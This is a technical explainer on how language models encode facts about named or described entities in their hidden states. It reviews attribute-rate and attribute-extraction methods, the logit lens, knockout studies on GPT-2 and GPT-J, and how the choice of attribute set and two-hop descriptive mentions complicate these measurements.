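# Detecting entity enrichment in hidden states with attribute rates and attribute-extraction prompts

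## How language models represent a named or described entity

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes an entity's name, it encodes facts about that entity in its internal numbers. This process is called entity enrichment. For example, when GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes the input "Iron Man", the numbers it holds at the end of the name point to "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" well before it produces any output, even though the input doesn't mention comics. Facts of this kind, and the words that stand for them, are the entity's attributes.

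Two common ways to detect enrichment are the attribute rate and attribute-extraction prompts. The attribute rate is the share of words decoded from a hidden state that appear in a list of the entity's known attributes. With attribute-extraction prompts, researchers insert the state at x in a new prompt, such as "The largest city in x", and let the model complete it. Researchers developed both methods on plain names, but a text can also refer to an entity by description, as "the performer of Imagine" refers to John Lennon. With descriptions, it is less clear whose attributes a measurement has found, and whether finding them means that the model has identified the entity described.

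### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, and the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea takes four of them: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2) that reflects little besides the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write it as a running sum:

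$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $i$ the token's position and $\ell$ the layer. The term $a$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Many researchers treat MLPs as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input triggers stored content. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

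Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a mask sets the attention weight on later tokens to zero. The hidden state at "Piet" therefore cannot draw on the rest of the name, while the state at the last token, "nea", can draw on all four tokens. This makes the last token the natural place for facts about the entity to accumulate.

Geva and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 relies on the last subject token when it completes a prompt about a subject. They allowed the end of the prompt to attend to only one of the subject's tokens at a time. When they hid the last subject token, the probability of the model's answer typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. When they hid the other subject tokens and left the last one visible, the prediction usually stayed the same.

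A name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" makes it easy to see a model combine the words of a name at its last token, because "Wales" means something else on its own. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had the model Vicuna 13B describe the hidden state at the end of this name. It described a country from the first three layers, a royal title from the next two, and Diana herself from the sixth. The state at the end of the name is also more useful for retrieval than the state at the end of the sentence. *NER Retriever* (2025), a system that searches text for entities of a requested type, had a retrieval precision of 0.19 with the former and 0.03 with the latter.

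### The logit lens, patching and knockout

A hidden state is a list of numbers, so any claim about what it contains depends on the method used to read it. A fact is decodable if a stated method can recover it from the state, even if the model does not use it.

The logit lens is the simplest method. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the output matrix that a model applies after its last layer and applied it to hidden states from the middle:

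$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_U$ the output matrix. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The trick works because the layers make additions to one running vector, which tends to keep the middle states in roughly the coordinates that the output matrix expects. In early layers the match is poor and the top tokens are often nonsense. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens gives a partial view, since a state can hold information that no ranking of tokens would reveal. It can mix things up as well. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the lists that Geva and colleagues printed contain "NHL" and "Oilers", but also "Jr" and "Sr", which are probably guesses at how the name continues.

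The logit lens is still used on recent models. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a refinement that first corrects for the way coordinates shift between layers. The paper reports that the plain logit lens agreed closely with the refined one in the last several layers and was less reliable in earlier layers, though still quite useful.

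Patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run, then lets the remaining layers finish. Causal tracing uses patching to locate information. Researchers add noise to the subject's name until the model fails, then put back single states from an undisturbed run to see which of them restore the correct answer. Patchscopes uses patching to decode a state, by inserting it into a prompt designed to make the model describe what the state contains. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that, in this second use, the layers after the patch can add information that was not in the patched state.

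Knockout disables part of a model's computation. To knock out a sublayer, researchers set its output ($a$ or $m$ in the sum above) to zero at a chosen position. To knock out an attention link, they set the corresponding entry of the mask to minus infinity before the model computes its attention weights. This makes the weight zero, so one position can't attend to the other at that layer. Information can still move between the positions at a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked links over several consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. A large drop in the right answer's probability shows that the prediction depended on the link. It doesn't show what information passed along the link, which researchers usually study with the logit lens or patching.

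### The three-step account of factual recall

Geva and colleagues combined these tools to follow a single fact through GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute that the prompt asks for. They described the recall as a sequence of three steps:

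1. The early layers enrich the subject. The hidden state at its last token comes to carry many attributes.
2. The relation reaches the last position of the prompt, here the token "by".
3. The last position attends to the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

The enrichment in step 1 cannot depend on the question when the subject comes first. In "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" has no access to "owned", so the model must encode facts about Beats Music without information about which one will be relevant. In the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, the early MLPs produced most of this enrichment.

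The evidence for the order of steps 2 and 3 comes from attention knockout. Blocking attention from the last position to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent, mainly in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60 percent, in the middle and upper layers. Part of this larger drop is an artefact of GPT-like models, which depend heavily on the first token in the text. When that token was left visible, the largest drop for the subject tokens was about 40 percent, but the effect of blocking non-subject tokens still peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking subject tokens.

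To study how the model extracts the answer, Geva and colleagues read the attention outputs that arrive at the last position. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one of these outputs had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 percent for the MLP outputs. At the moment of extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention was not merely copying the subject's most prominent word. Extraction also depended on enrichment, falling by up to half when attention received subject states from early layers instead of the enriched ones.

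The account still holds in outline, but a single handover from the subject to the last position is too simple. Popović and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call a version of the account the canonical picture, and cite later work in which several mechanisms at the subject, relation and last positions each contribute to the answer.

The role of the MLPs also varies with the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs at the last subject token again mattered most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, causal tracing attributed a large share of the effect to early attention. However, in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disabling the most important MLP layers within the tracing set-up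 removed 83.55 percent of the effect, while disabling the most important attention layers removed only 8.25 percent. Choe and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to attention's ability to route information around a block, and a full knockout of early attention did cause a substantial drop. Attention may therefore join the MLPs in enriching the subject in these models. The location, early layers at the last token of the name, is much the same as in GPT-2.

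### What enrichment is distinct from

Enrichment means that the hidden state at an entity's mention comes to carry facts about that entity. It is easy to confuse this with the state preserving the input text. If one can reconstruct "Eiffel tower" from the state at "tower", the state preserves the name, but it may not contain the facts that the tower is in Paris, is made of iron and dates from 1889.

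In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a small vector that prompts a model to write out a full name from the hidden state at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so models treat names differently from arbitrary strings. They also reproduced names that are frequent in training data more reliably. Exact recovery rose to 93 percent for Phi-2 when it could also attend to the original sentence. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not, in general, store the whole name, since a model that can attend to earlier tokens has little need to copy them. A hidden state could therefore encode many of an entity's attributes and still be a poor record of the text.

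Identification is a separate property, which means that the model tells an entity apart from others and treats its various names as referring to the same entity. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well the hidden states of each entity form a separate cluster, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Across five models, the best layers scored 0.8 to 0.9 for names that several entities share and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states for the country Georgia and the U.S. state Georgia are mixed together at the input but clearly separate by layer 8 of 32. The models did worse when an entity's names look nothing alike, scoring only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

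Two separate clusters show that the model distinguishes the two Georgias, but not that the hidden states in either cluster encode attributes such as Tbilisi or Atlanta. A hidden state can also encode related attributes without distinguishing the entity. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", as one would expect if the model had placed the name in Southeast Asia without identifying the man. Entity separation and attribute richness may also peak at different depths. Sakata and colleagues found the clearest separation about a fifth of the way through the layers, whereas Geva and colleagues found attribute-rich states in the middle and upper layers. They studied different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

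### Two-hop queries and the shared token

A two-hop query chains two facts and describes the entity that links them instead of naming it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) writes a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. In its example, the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" combines (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) with (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). In general form, the two facts are $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$, where $e_1$ is the source entity (Imagine), $e_2$ the bridge entity (Lennon) and $e_3$ the answer entity (Ono).

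In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the phrase "the performer of Imagine" is a descriptive mention of John Lennon, who is not named. First-hop resolution is the model's internal identification of Lennon from that phrase. A correct answer does not prove that the model identified him, because Imagine and Yoko Ono often appear together in writing and the model could have associated them directly. Researchers call this a shortcut. Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts by deleting parts of the prompt. They discarded the query if a model still produced Yoko Ono after "The spouse of Imagine is".

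Recent models use bridge entities at least some of the time. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Anthropic researchers swapped the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer matching the new entity in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They swapped the directions at every token position at once, so the result does not show whether the bridge entity is represented at the end of the description.

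In a prompt that begins "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the last token of "Imagine" ends both the song's title and the description of its performer, John Lennon. Biran and colleagues call this position $t_1$ and the last token of the whole prompt $t_2$. The attention mask allows the hidden state at $t_1$ to draw on "the performer of" as well as the title, so it may carry the song's attributes, Lennon's, or both. It can also draw on "The spouse of", so the architecture doesn't rule out Yoko Ono's attributes either.

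The attributes of the song and its performer also overlap. "Lennon" is a fact about the song, so a model that enriches "Imagine" in the ordinary way could produce it without using the word "performer". "Piano" suits the song and the singer equally. The wording "Imagine's performer" separates the two mentions, because the description ends on "performer", one or more tokens after the title. If the sentence begins with "Imagine", the state at the title depends on the title alone, so any attributes of Lennon there must come from the song.

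## Choosing what counts as an entity's attributes

Both methods compare the words obtained from a hidden state with a list of attributes that researchers chose beforehand, so the choice of list can change the result. For example, "piano" fits both John Lennon and his song, but it counts as evidence of Lennon if it is on his list. Researchers use either a bag of words, which is an unordered collection of words from texts that mention the entity, or a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.

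### Word sets from Wikipedia

Geva and colleagues wanted to know how many of the tokens that a hidden state points to have something to do with the subject. Human judges would have been unreliable, because people often disagree about how closely two words are related, especially when one is a noun and the other a verb or an adjective. The researchers therefore built a set for each subject automatically:

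1. They searched the English Wikipedia, as it stood on 13 October 2021, for the subject's name and took the 100 best-matching paragraphs. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks a text by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight on rare words.
2. They kept a paragraph only if the exact name appeared in its text or in the title of its page or section. A search for "2020 Summer Olympics" can also return paragraphs about the 2004 games, and this step removes them. It left an average of 58.1 paragraphs per subject for the GPT-2 prompts and 54.3 for the GPT-J prompts.
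3. They split the paragraphs into the model's own tokens and removed duplicates.
4. They removed tokens of fewer than three characters, which are mostly fragments such as "'s", and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with".

The final sets averaged 1,154.4 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,073.1 for GPT-J, so a token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 would be in a given set a little over 2 percent of the time.

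These rules have some odd effects. The length rule excludes "UK", as well as "3" and "2", which are among GPT-2's top tokens for Iron Man, presumably from the titles of the film's sequels. One piece of information can also count several times. The top tokens for the iPod Classic include "speaker", "speakers", "headphone" and "headphones", and the recipe counts each one that occurs in the paragraphs as a separate attribute.

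### Lists of facts

A fact list gives each attribute's relation to the entity. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, compiled a dataset of 47 relations, which later researchers have reused. Its factual part has 26 relations and 9,696 facts, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The other relations cover common sense, word forms and social biases. Six of the factual relations come from the database Wikidata and the others from CounterFact, the source of Geva and colleagues' prompts. Each relation has a template, such as "[subject] plays the", which turns a fact into a prompt.

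An entity's attribute set is then the list of objects that the dataset pairs with it. Each match has a definite meaning. For example, "trumpet" is on Davis's list as the instrument he plays. However, the list is short. The dataset has four relations for countries: capital, largest city, currency and language. For France they would yield only three different words, since Paris is both the capital and the largest city. For a superhero, the relations cover the character's civilian identity and archenemy, so "Tony" could match for Iron Man but "armor" and "comics" could not, although they are just as good a sign of enrichment.

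Fact lists suit attribute-extraction prompts, which test for one fact at a time, while bags of words suit the attribute rate, which counts matches among many tokens at once.

The dataset also records only one object per fact, even when several are correct, as when a fruit has more than one outside colour. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect their results, because they study whichever object the model predicts. But when the recorded objects serve as an attribute set, a correct attribute missing from the set counts as a failure.

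### Keeping only the facts a model knows

Researchers have to limit a fact list to the facts that the model completes correctly when given the entity's name. If GPT-J never learned who someone's mother was, a failure to decode her name from the hidden state reflects that gap and isn't evidence about whether enrichment took place. GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 of the 9,696 factual prompts, so a hidden state that contained all of those 4,652 facts would still score only 48 percent on the full list.

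Keeping only attributes the model knows is even more important for descriptions. If Lennon's birthplace is missing from the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine", the model may have failed to identify Lennon, or it may not know where he was born. If it can correctly complete "John Lennon was born in the city of", not knowing his birthplace is no longer a plausible explanation.

The filtered list is different for every model. Of 994 facts about people's mothers, GPT-2 XL completed about 84 correctly, GPT-J 183 and LLaMA-13B 614. Scoring two models on their own filtered lists therefore tests them on different facts, and a fair comparison would use only the facts that both complete correctly.

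Researchers also differ in how strictly they filter facts. Hernandez and colleagues kept a fact only if, after a few worked examples of the same relation, the model's top prediction matched the first token of the object. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept a fact if the object appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens the model wrote. This allows fluent answers that don't begin with the object, but also gives the model more chances to mention the object by accident. They started with 33 of the relations and kept 12 for GPT-J, partly because they also dropped relations with fewer than 15 samples.

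Filtering has a less obvious side effect, which is visible in the counts that Hernandez and colleagues report for GPT-J:

| Relation | Facts | Different objects | Facts GPT-J completed correctly | Objects with a unique first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's continent | 947 | 5 | 84% | 100% |
| Person's native language | 919 | 30 | 78% | 100% |
| Person's occupation | 821 | 31 | 16% | 100% |
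| Landmark's country | 836 | 91 | 68% | 100% |
| Company's headquarters | 674 | 163 | 47% | 100% |
| Company's chief executive | 298 | 287 | 30% | 72% |
| Person's mother | 994 | 962 | 18% | 40% |
| Person's father | 991 | 968 | 21% | 41% |

Knowing a landmark's continent barely narrows down which landmark a text refers to, because hundreds of landmarks share it, whereas a mother's name nearly identifies a person. In most rows, GPT-J gave the more distinctive attributes correctly less often, so a filtered list tends to lose the attributes that best distinguish entities. Occupation is an exception, perhaps because many people have had several occupations and the list accepts only one.

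### Where the sets go wrong

Some attribute words fit many entities. GPT-J's top tokens for the American football player Joe Montana include "career", "retired", "football" and "quarterback". The first two fit almost any former athlete, and even "quarterback" fits hundreds of players. A model that encoded only the type of person would score well on a bag containing these words.

One remedy is to drop words that are common across the sets. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, did this for research topics instead of entities. They collected sentences about each topic and excluded any word that appeared in the sentences for more than 80 percent of the topics, or 50 percent in a stricter version. In artificial intelligence, the 80 percent rule removes "learning". For the topic "reinforcement learning", the 80 percent list includes "rewards" and "transition",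 while the 50 percent list has more specialised terms such as "Bellman" and "bandit".

For entities, the result would depend on the comparison group. "Retired" is rare in text about countries but common in text about athletes, so a useful list for Joe Montana requires comparing him with other football players. With a fact list, the number of different objects in a relation already shows how widely an attribute is shared.

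**Entities with overlapping sets.** Paragraphs that mention Paris often mention France, so the two entities' bags of words will have many words in common. This is especially a problem in a two-hop query that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, in which the tower is the source entity, France is the bridge and Paris is the answer. In Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, the top tokens for the Eiffel Tower include "Seine", which fits all three entities. Fact lists overlap less, but "French" is the language of both the country and the city, and "Paris" is an attribute of France as well as the name of the answer entity.

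**Multi-token attributes.** The logit lens ranks single tokens, so "New York City" can never appear as one item. The token "New" has three characters and passes the length rule, so it could count as an attribute of any entity whose paragraphs mention New York, New Zealand or the New Testament.

Fact lists have the same difficulty if researchers check only the first token of the object, as Hernandez and colleagues did. Their 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, because many of the names begin with "University of". LLaMA-13B splits years into digits, so every president's birth year in the dataset starts with the token "1", and the researchers left that relation out for this model. An attribute-extraction prompt avoids the problem because the model writes out its answer, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues could search the generated text for the object's full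 name.

**Rare entities.** One of the prompts that Geva and colleagues used is about Siemiatycze, a town in Poland. A place like this has fewer paragraphs on Wikipedia than Paris does, so its bag is likely to be smaller and less likely to contain a relevant token. The rule about titles helps a little, because it admits paragraphs from the town's own article that don't repeat the name.

The model may also have learned less about such entities. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna models describe the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset, the descriptions of the least popular ones were much less similar to Wikipedia's. A low attribute rate for Siemiatycze could therefore come from a small attribute set, a poorly enriched hidden state, or both. A filtered fact list separates these causes because it needs only one object per relation, and the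 filter shows whether the model has learned that object. However, the filter will also remove most facts about obscure entities, so the results will apply mainly to famous ones.

The recipe can count a word as an attribute merely because it appears in a retained paragraph. For example, GPT-2 associates "Thailand" and "Bangkok" with Sukarno. Neither describes him, but both would count as his attributes if a single retained paragraph on Southeast Asian politics mentioned them. Because the recipe ignores grammar, even a sentence saying that he never visited Bangkok would add the city to his set. "Circa", one of GPT-2's top tokens for the Roman Republic, is not an attribute of anything, but it is long enough to pass the filter and common in articles on ancient history.

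A fact list excludes such words, but fact lists aren't always better, because nearby words help show what a model might associate with a source entity.

### Subtracting the song from the singer

For the query about the spouse of the performer of Imagine, one can isolate the attributes that point to Lennon, the bridge entity, by removing from his set everything that is also in the song's:

$$A_{\text{Lennon}} \setminus A_{\text{Imagine}}$$

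The following example is a small one made by hand, not the output of a published recipe:

| Word | Link to Lennon | Link to the song | In Lennon's set only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon | surname | performer | no |
| piano | played it | prominent on the recording | no |
| Ono | wife | co-producer | no |
| 1971 | year he released the song | year of release | no |
| Beatles | former band | none directly | depends on the set |
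| Liverpool | birthplace | none | yes |
| 1940 | year of birth | none | yes |
| Quarrymen | early band | none | yes |
| Julian | elder son | none | yes |
| Sean | younger son | none | yes |

A model could produce "Lennon", "piano", "Ono" and "1971" whether it had identified Lennon or had enriched "Imagine" purely as a song title, so finding these words doesn't favor either explanation.

"Liverpool" is different, because it is more likely if the model has identified Lennon than if it has enriched only the song. In terms of probability, a word $w$ can separate the bridge from the source only if

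$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{Lennon identified})}{P(w \mid \text{song only})} > 1$$

The ratio is close to 1 for a shared attribute and higher for "Liverpool", although the model could have learned to associate the song with the city from texts that mention both.

The choice of set matters for a word like "Beatles". A fact list for the song would contain its performer, album, year and record label but not "Beatles", so subtracting the list would leave the word as evidence for Lennon. A bag of words would probably contain "Beatles", since articles about the song tend to mention his former band, so subtracting the bag would remove it. The bag is safer here because a model could easily get from the title to "Beatles" without using the description.

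The two entities therefore call for different kinds of set. The source needs a broad one, because any associated word that is missing from it will look like evidence for the bridge. The bridge needs a strict one, containing only attributes that are true and that the model knows. Since the state at "Imagine" may also carry attributes of Yoko Ono, the answer entity, a careful test would subtract hers too:

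$$D = F_{\text{Lennon}} \setminus (B_{\text{Imagine}} \cup B_{\text{Ono}})$$

Here $F$ is a filtered fact list and $B$ is a bag of words. "Sean" drops out at this step because he is also Ono's son. "Julian", Lennon's son from his first marriage, should stay unless his name appears in the paragraphs about Ono or the song. "Liverpool" would also drop out if it appeared in those paragraphs.

The title is another problem because "Imagine" is also an ordinary verb and part of other names. A Wikipedia search for it could return paragraphs about the band Imagine Dragons, which the exact-name rule would accept. These would displace paragraphs about the song from the 100, so the subtraction could miss words associated with the song, and those words could be wrongly counted as evidence for Lennon. A search that specifies the song would be safer.

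Yang and colleagues used a similar subtraction when they edited hidden states to lower the scores of tokens that were in the bridge's set but not the source's. They didn't remove words that the bridge shared with the answer, and they calculated attribute rates with the full, overlapping sets.

Subtraction also makes the set much smaller. A Wikipedia bag contains more than a thousand possible matches, while a list like Lennon's may have only three or four left. One match or miss is then weak evidence about a single query, so researchers need to combine results from many queries.

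## The attribute rate and how it changes across layers

To calculate the attribute rate, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to a hidden state, took the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were in the subject's attribute set:

$$\mathrm{AR}_k(h, A) = \frac{|T_k(h) \cap A|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(h)$ is the set of the top $k$ tokens read from the hidden state $h$, and $A$ is the attribute set. They used $k = 50$, so the rate is 50 percent when 25 of those tokens are in $A$.

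In information retrieval, this kind of score is called precision. It measures how much of the list is relevant, but gives little information about how many of the entity's attributes the list covers. A list of 50 relevant tokens would still cover only about 4 percent of a set of 1,154.

### A worked example

Geva and colleagues listed some of the top tokens for the iPod Classic at several layers, leaving out stopwords and word fragments. The table below scores the first ten listed tokens for each of three GPT-2 layers against a small set made up for this example: iPod, Apple, Mini, iPhone, iOS, audio, music, version, speakers and headphones.

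| Layer (of 48) | Tokens | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Edition, Ribbon, Series, Mini, version, Card, CR, XL, MX, XT | Mini, version | 2/10 = 20% |
| 35 | iPod, Bluetooth, Apple, Mini, iPhone, iOS, speaker, Edition, Android, Controller | iPod, Apple, Mini, iPhone, iOS | 5/10 = 50% |
| 40 | iPod, headphone, Bluetooth, speakers, speaker, Apple, iPhone, iOS, audio, headphones | iPod, speakers, Apple, iPhone, iOS, audio, headphones | 7/10 = 70% |

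The result depends heavily on which words are in the set. Matching is exact, so "speaker" and "headphone" don't count at layer 40, even though their plurals do. Adding these two words and "Bluetooth" to the set would raise the rate to 100 percent at layer 40 and 70 percent at layer 35, and leave it at 20 percent at layer 25. The iPod Classic had no Bluetooth, but a real set would include the word if one retained paragraph mentioned it when comparing the iPod with a newer player.

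The token "iPod" is part of the subject's name. Since the recipe selects paragraphs by that name, most of the name's longer tokens will be in the set. A hidden state that only preserved the name could therefore score above zero without carrying any facts about the subject.

At layer 25, tokens such as "CR" and "XL" are too short to be in a real set. Geva and colleagues describe using a length filter to build the set but don't mention applying it to the model's 50 tokens. If 15 of those 50 are stopwords or short fragments, the highest possible rate is 70 percent.

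### What a score means

If one drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, the expected rate would be the set's share of the vocabulary. For an average GPT-2 set this is

$$\frac{|A|}{|V|} \approx \frac{1{,}154}{50{,}000} \approx 2.3\%$$

or 1.15 matches in a list of 50. The corresponding figure for GPT-J is 2.1 percent.

The expected rate is the same for every $k$, but a short list is much noisier. With $k = 10$, about one random list in five would contain at least one match and so score 10 percent or more. With $k = 50$, a score of 10 percent requires five matches, and fewer than one random list in a hundred would have that many.

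For a real hidden state, $k$ also determines how far down the ranking the count goes. If $k$ were the size of the whole vocabulary, every state would score 2.3 percent, whatever it encoded. The rate weights the first and fiftieth tokens equally, so two rates are comparable only if they use the same $k$.

The size of the set affects the rate more directly, because a larger set allows more matches while the denominator stays at $k$. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried several list lengths and set sizes on the largest GPT-2. The curves across layers had similar shapes, but larger sets gave higher rates.

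When an attribute set $A$ has fewer than $k$ members, the rate cannot exceed $|A|/k$. If three or four words remain on John Lennon's list after removing the words that are also on the lists for the song and Yoko Ono, the maximum with $k = 50$ is 6 or 8 percent. A low rate on such a short list could be the highest possible, so it makes more sense to report the number of matches or the ranks of the individual words.

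The uniform baseline is also too low. Words such as "first" and "American" pass the stopword filter and occur in paragraphs about all kinds of subjects. Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary often yields common words, so an unrelated state would probably score more than 2.3 percent. Geva and colleagues included several better baselines that use real hidden states.

### The curves for GPT-2 and GPT-J

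Geva and colleagues calculated the rate at every layer for 1,209 queries in GPT-2 and 1,199 in GPT-J. They compared four positions in the prompt:

- the first token of the subject
- the last token of the subject
- the token right after the subject
- the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer

In both models, the rate at the last subject token rose throughout the layers and came close to 50 percent, so almost 25 of the top 50 tokens were in the subject's set. That is about 20 times as many as drawing tokens uniformly at random would give. From the middle layers on, this rate was well above the rates at the other three positions.

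All four states come from the same prompt and are compared with the same attribute set, so common words in the set cannot by themselves explain the difference in attribute rates. The token after the subject can attend to the whole name, yet its rate was much lower, so access to the name isn't enough to produce a high rate. However, the model also uses the states at this token and the last token of the prompt for other purposes, such as predicting the next word, which could push attributes out of their top 50.

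Geva and colleagues also checked how much of the rate was present before the first layer. At that stage each token has only its static embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up for the token regardless of context. For "Pietro Mennea", they took the embeddings of "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and scored each one as well as their mean:

| Vector | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the subject's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
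| Best single token embedding of the subject | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Last subject token, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The best single embedding does surprisingly well, partly because many names contain a word that is informative on its own, such as "Olympics" in "2020 Summer Olympics", and tokens with similar embeddings are likely to be in the set too. The figure is also biased upward because it is the highest score among each subject's tokens, so longer names have more chances to score well.

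The attribute rate in the upper layers is almost 48 percentage points higher than the rate for uniform draws. It is also higher than the rate for the best single word in the name, by roughly 30 points in GPT-2 and 20 in GPT-J. The second comparison measures enrichment more closely because it accounts for what the model could get from one word of the name without combining it with the others. The layers still add a lot by this measure, but single words could explain a good part of the final score, especially in GPT-J.

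### Which sublayers raise the rate

To find out which part of the model adds the attributes, Geva and colleagues knocked out either the MLP or the attention sublayers at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. They then measured the attribute rate at a later layer, which was layer 40 in GPT-2. They repeated this for different starting layers.

Cancelling the early MLP sublayers lowered the attribute rate by about 88 percent on average, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30 percent. These are relative decreases, so a normal rate of 50 percent would fall to about 6 percent without the early MLP sublayers but stay above 35 percent without attention. That 6 percent would be only slightly above the 4.1 percent for the mean embedding. The pattern was similar at other layers of GPT-2 and at layer 22 of GPT-J.

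A knockout this large could damage the hidden state in general, since the later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training. The attention knockout partly addresses this concern, because it also removes ten layers of updates but does much less harm. However, the two kinds of update may differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 88 percent is specific to attributes.

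The MLP outputs give some further support. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the logit lens can decode each vector as it does a hidden state. Geva and colleagues inspected the 100 vectors that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2. For the hockey player Brett Hull, a vector in layer 4 decoded to tokens including "Hockey", "NHL" and "ESPN". For Leonard Bernstein, another vector in the same layer decoded to tokens including "violin", "opera" and "Orchestra". They chose these examples by hand and didn't measure how common such vectors were.

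Choe and colleagues later used the same type of knockout on other model families, with a more forgiving version of the rate. They thought that exact matching underestimates larger models, which may express the right idea in different words. They therefore counted a token if its meaning was close to that of any word in the set:

$$O_\tau = \{\, t \in T \mid \exists\, o \in O : \mathrm{sim}(t, o) \ge \tau \,\}$$

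$T$ is the model's top 50 tokens, and $O$ is a set built from Wikipedia much as before. Sentence-BERT, a separate model that represents texts as vectors, measures the similarity between two words, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.7. Matching by similarity lets "speaker" match "speakers", but it also raises the chance level, since a token only has to resemble one of the many words in $O$. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Geva and colleagues.

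The results, based on 100 prompts per model and knockouts of five layers at a time, were less tidy than a division into model families suggests:

| Model | Early sublayers whose removal lowered the rate most clearly |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | attention |
| Most Qwen-2.5 models | attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MLP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | both |
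| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | inconsistent |

Two LLaMA models of different sizes gave opposite results, so model family alone doesn't determine which sublayers matter. Choe and colleagues considered differences in architecture and in how the models split names into tokens, but they regard the cause as unclear. The finding that MLPs contribute most to enrichment is best treated as a result about GPT-2, GPT-J and some later models.

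### The rate in instruction-tuned models

The attribute rate does not always rise across layers, either. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) measured it in LLaMA-7B and in ten versions of that model further trained to follow instructions. They built attribute sets for 27,341 subjects, using up to 500 Wikipedia snippets per subject, and again used the top 50 tokens at the last subject token.

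The rate peaked at about 30 percent and fell after layer 25 of 32. Fierro and colleagues suggest that differences in the snippets and prompts explain the discrepancy with the earlier study, whose data they could not obtain. Their search ranked pages by criteria such as their age and number of incoming links, whereas BM25 favours paragraphs that repeat the subject's name. A popular page that mentions the subject once could therefore supply many irrelevant words.

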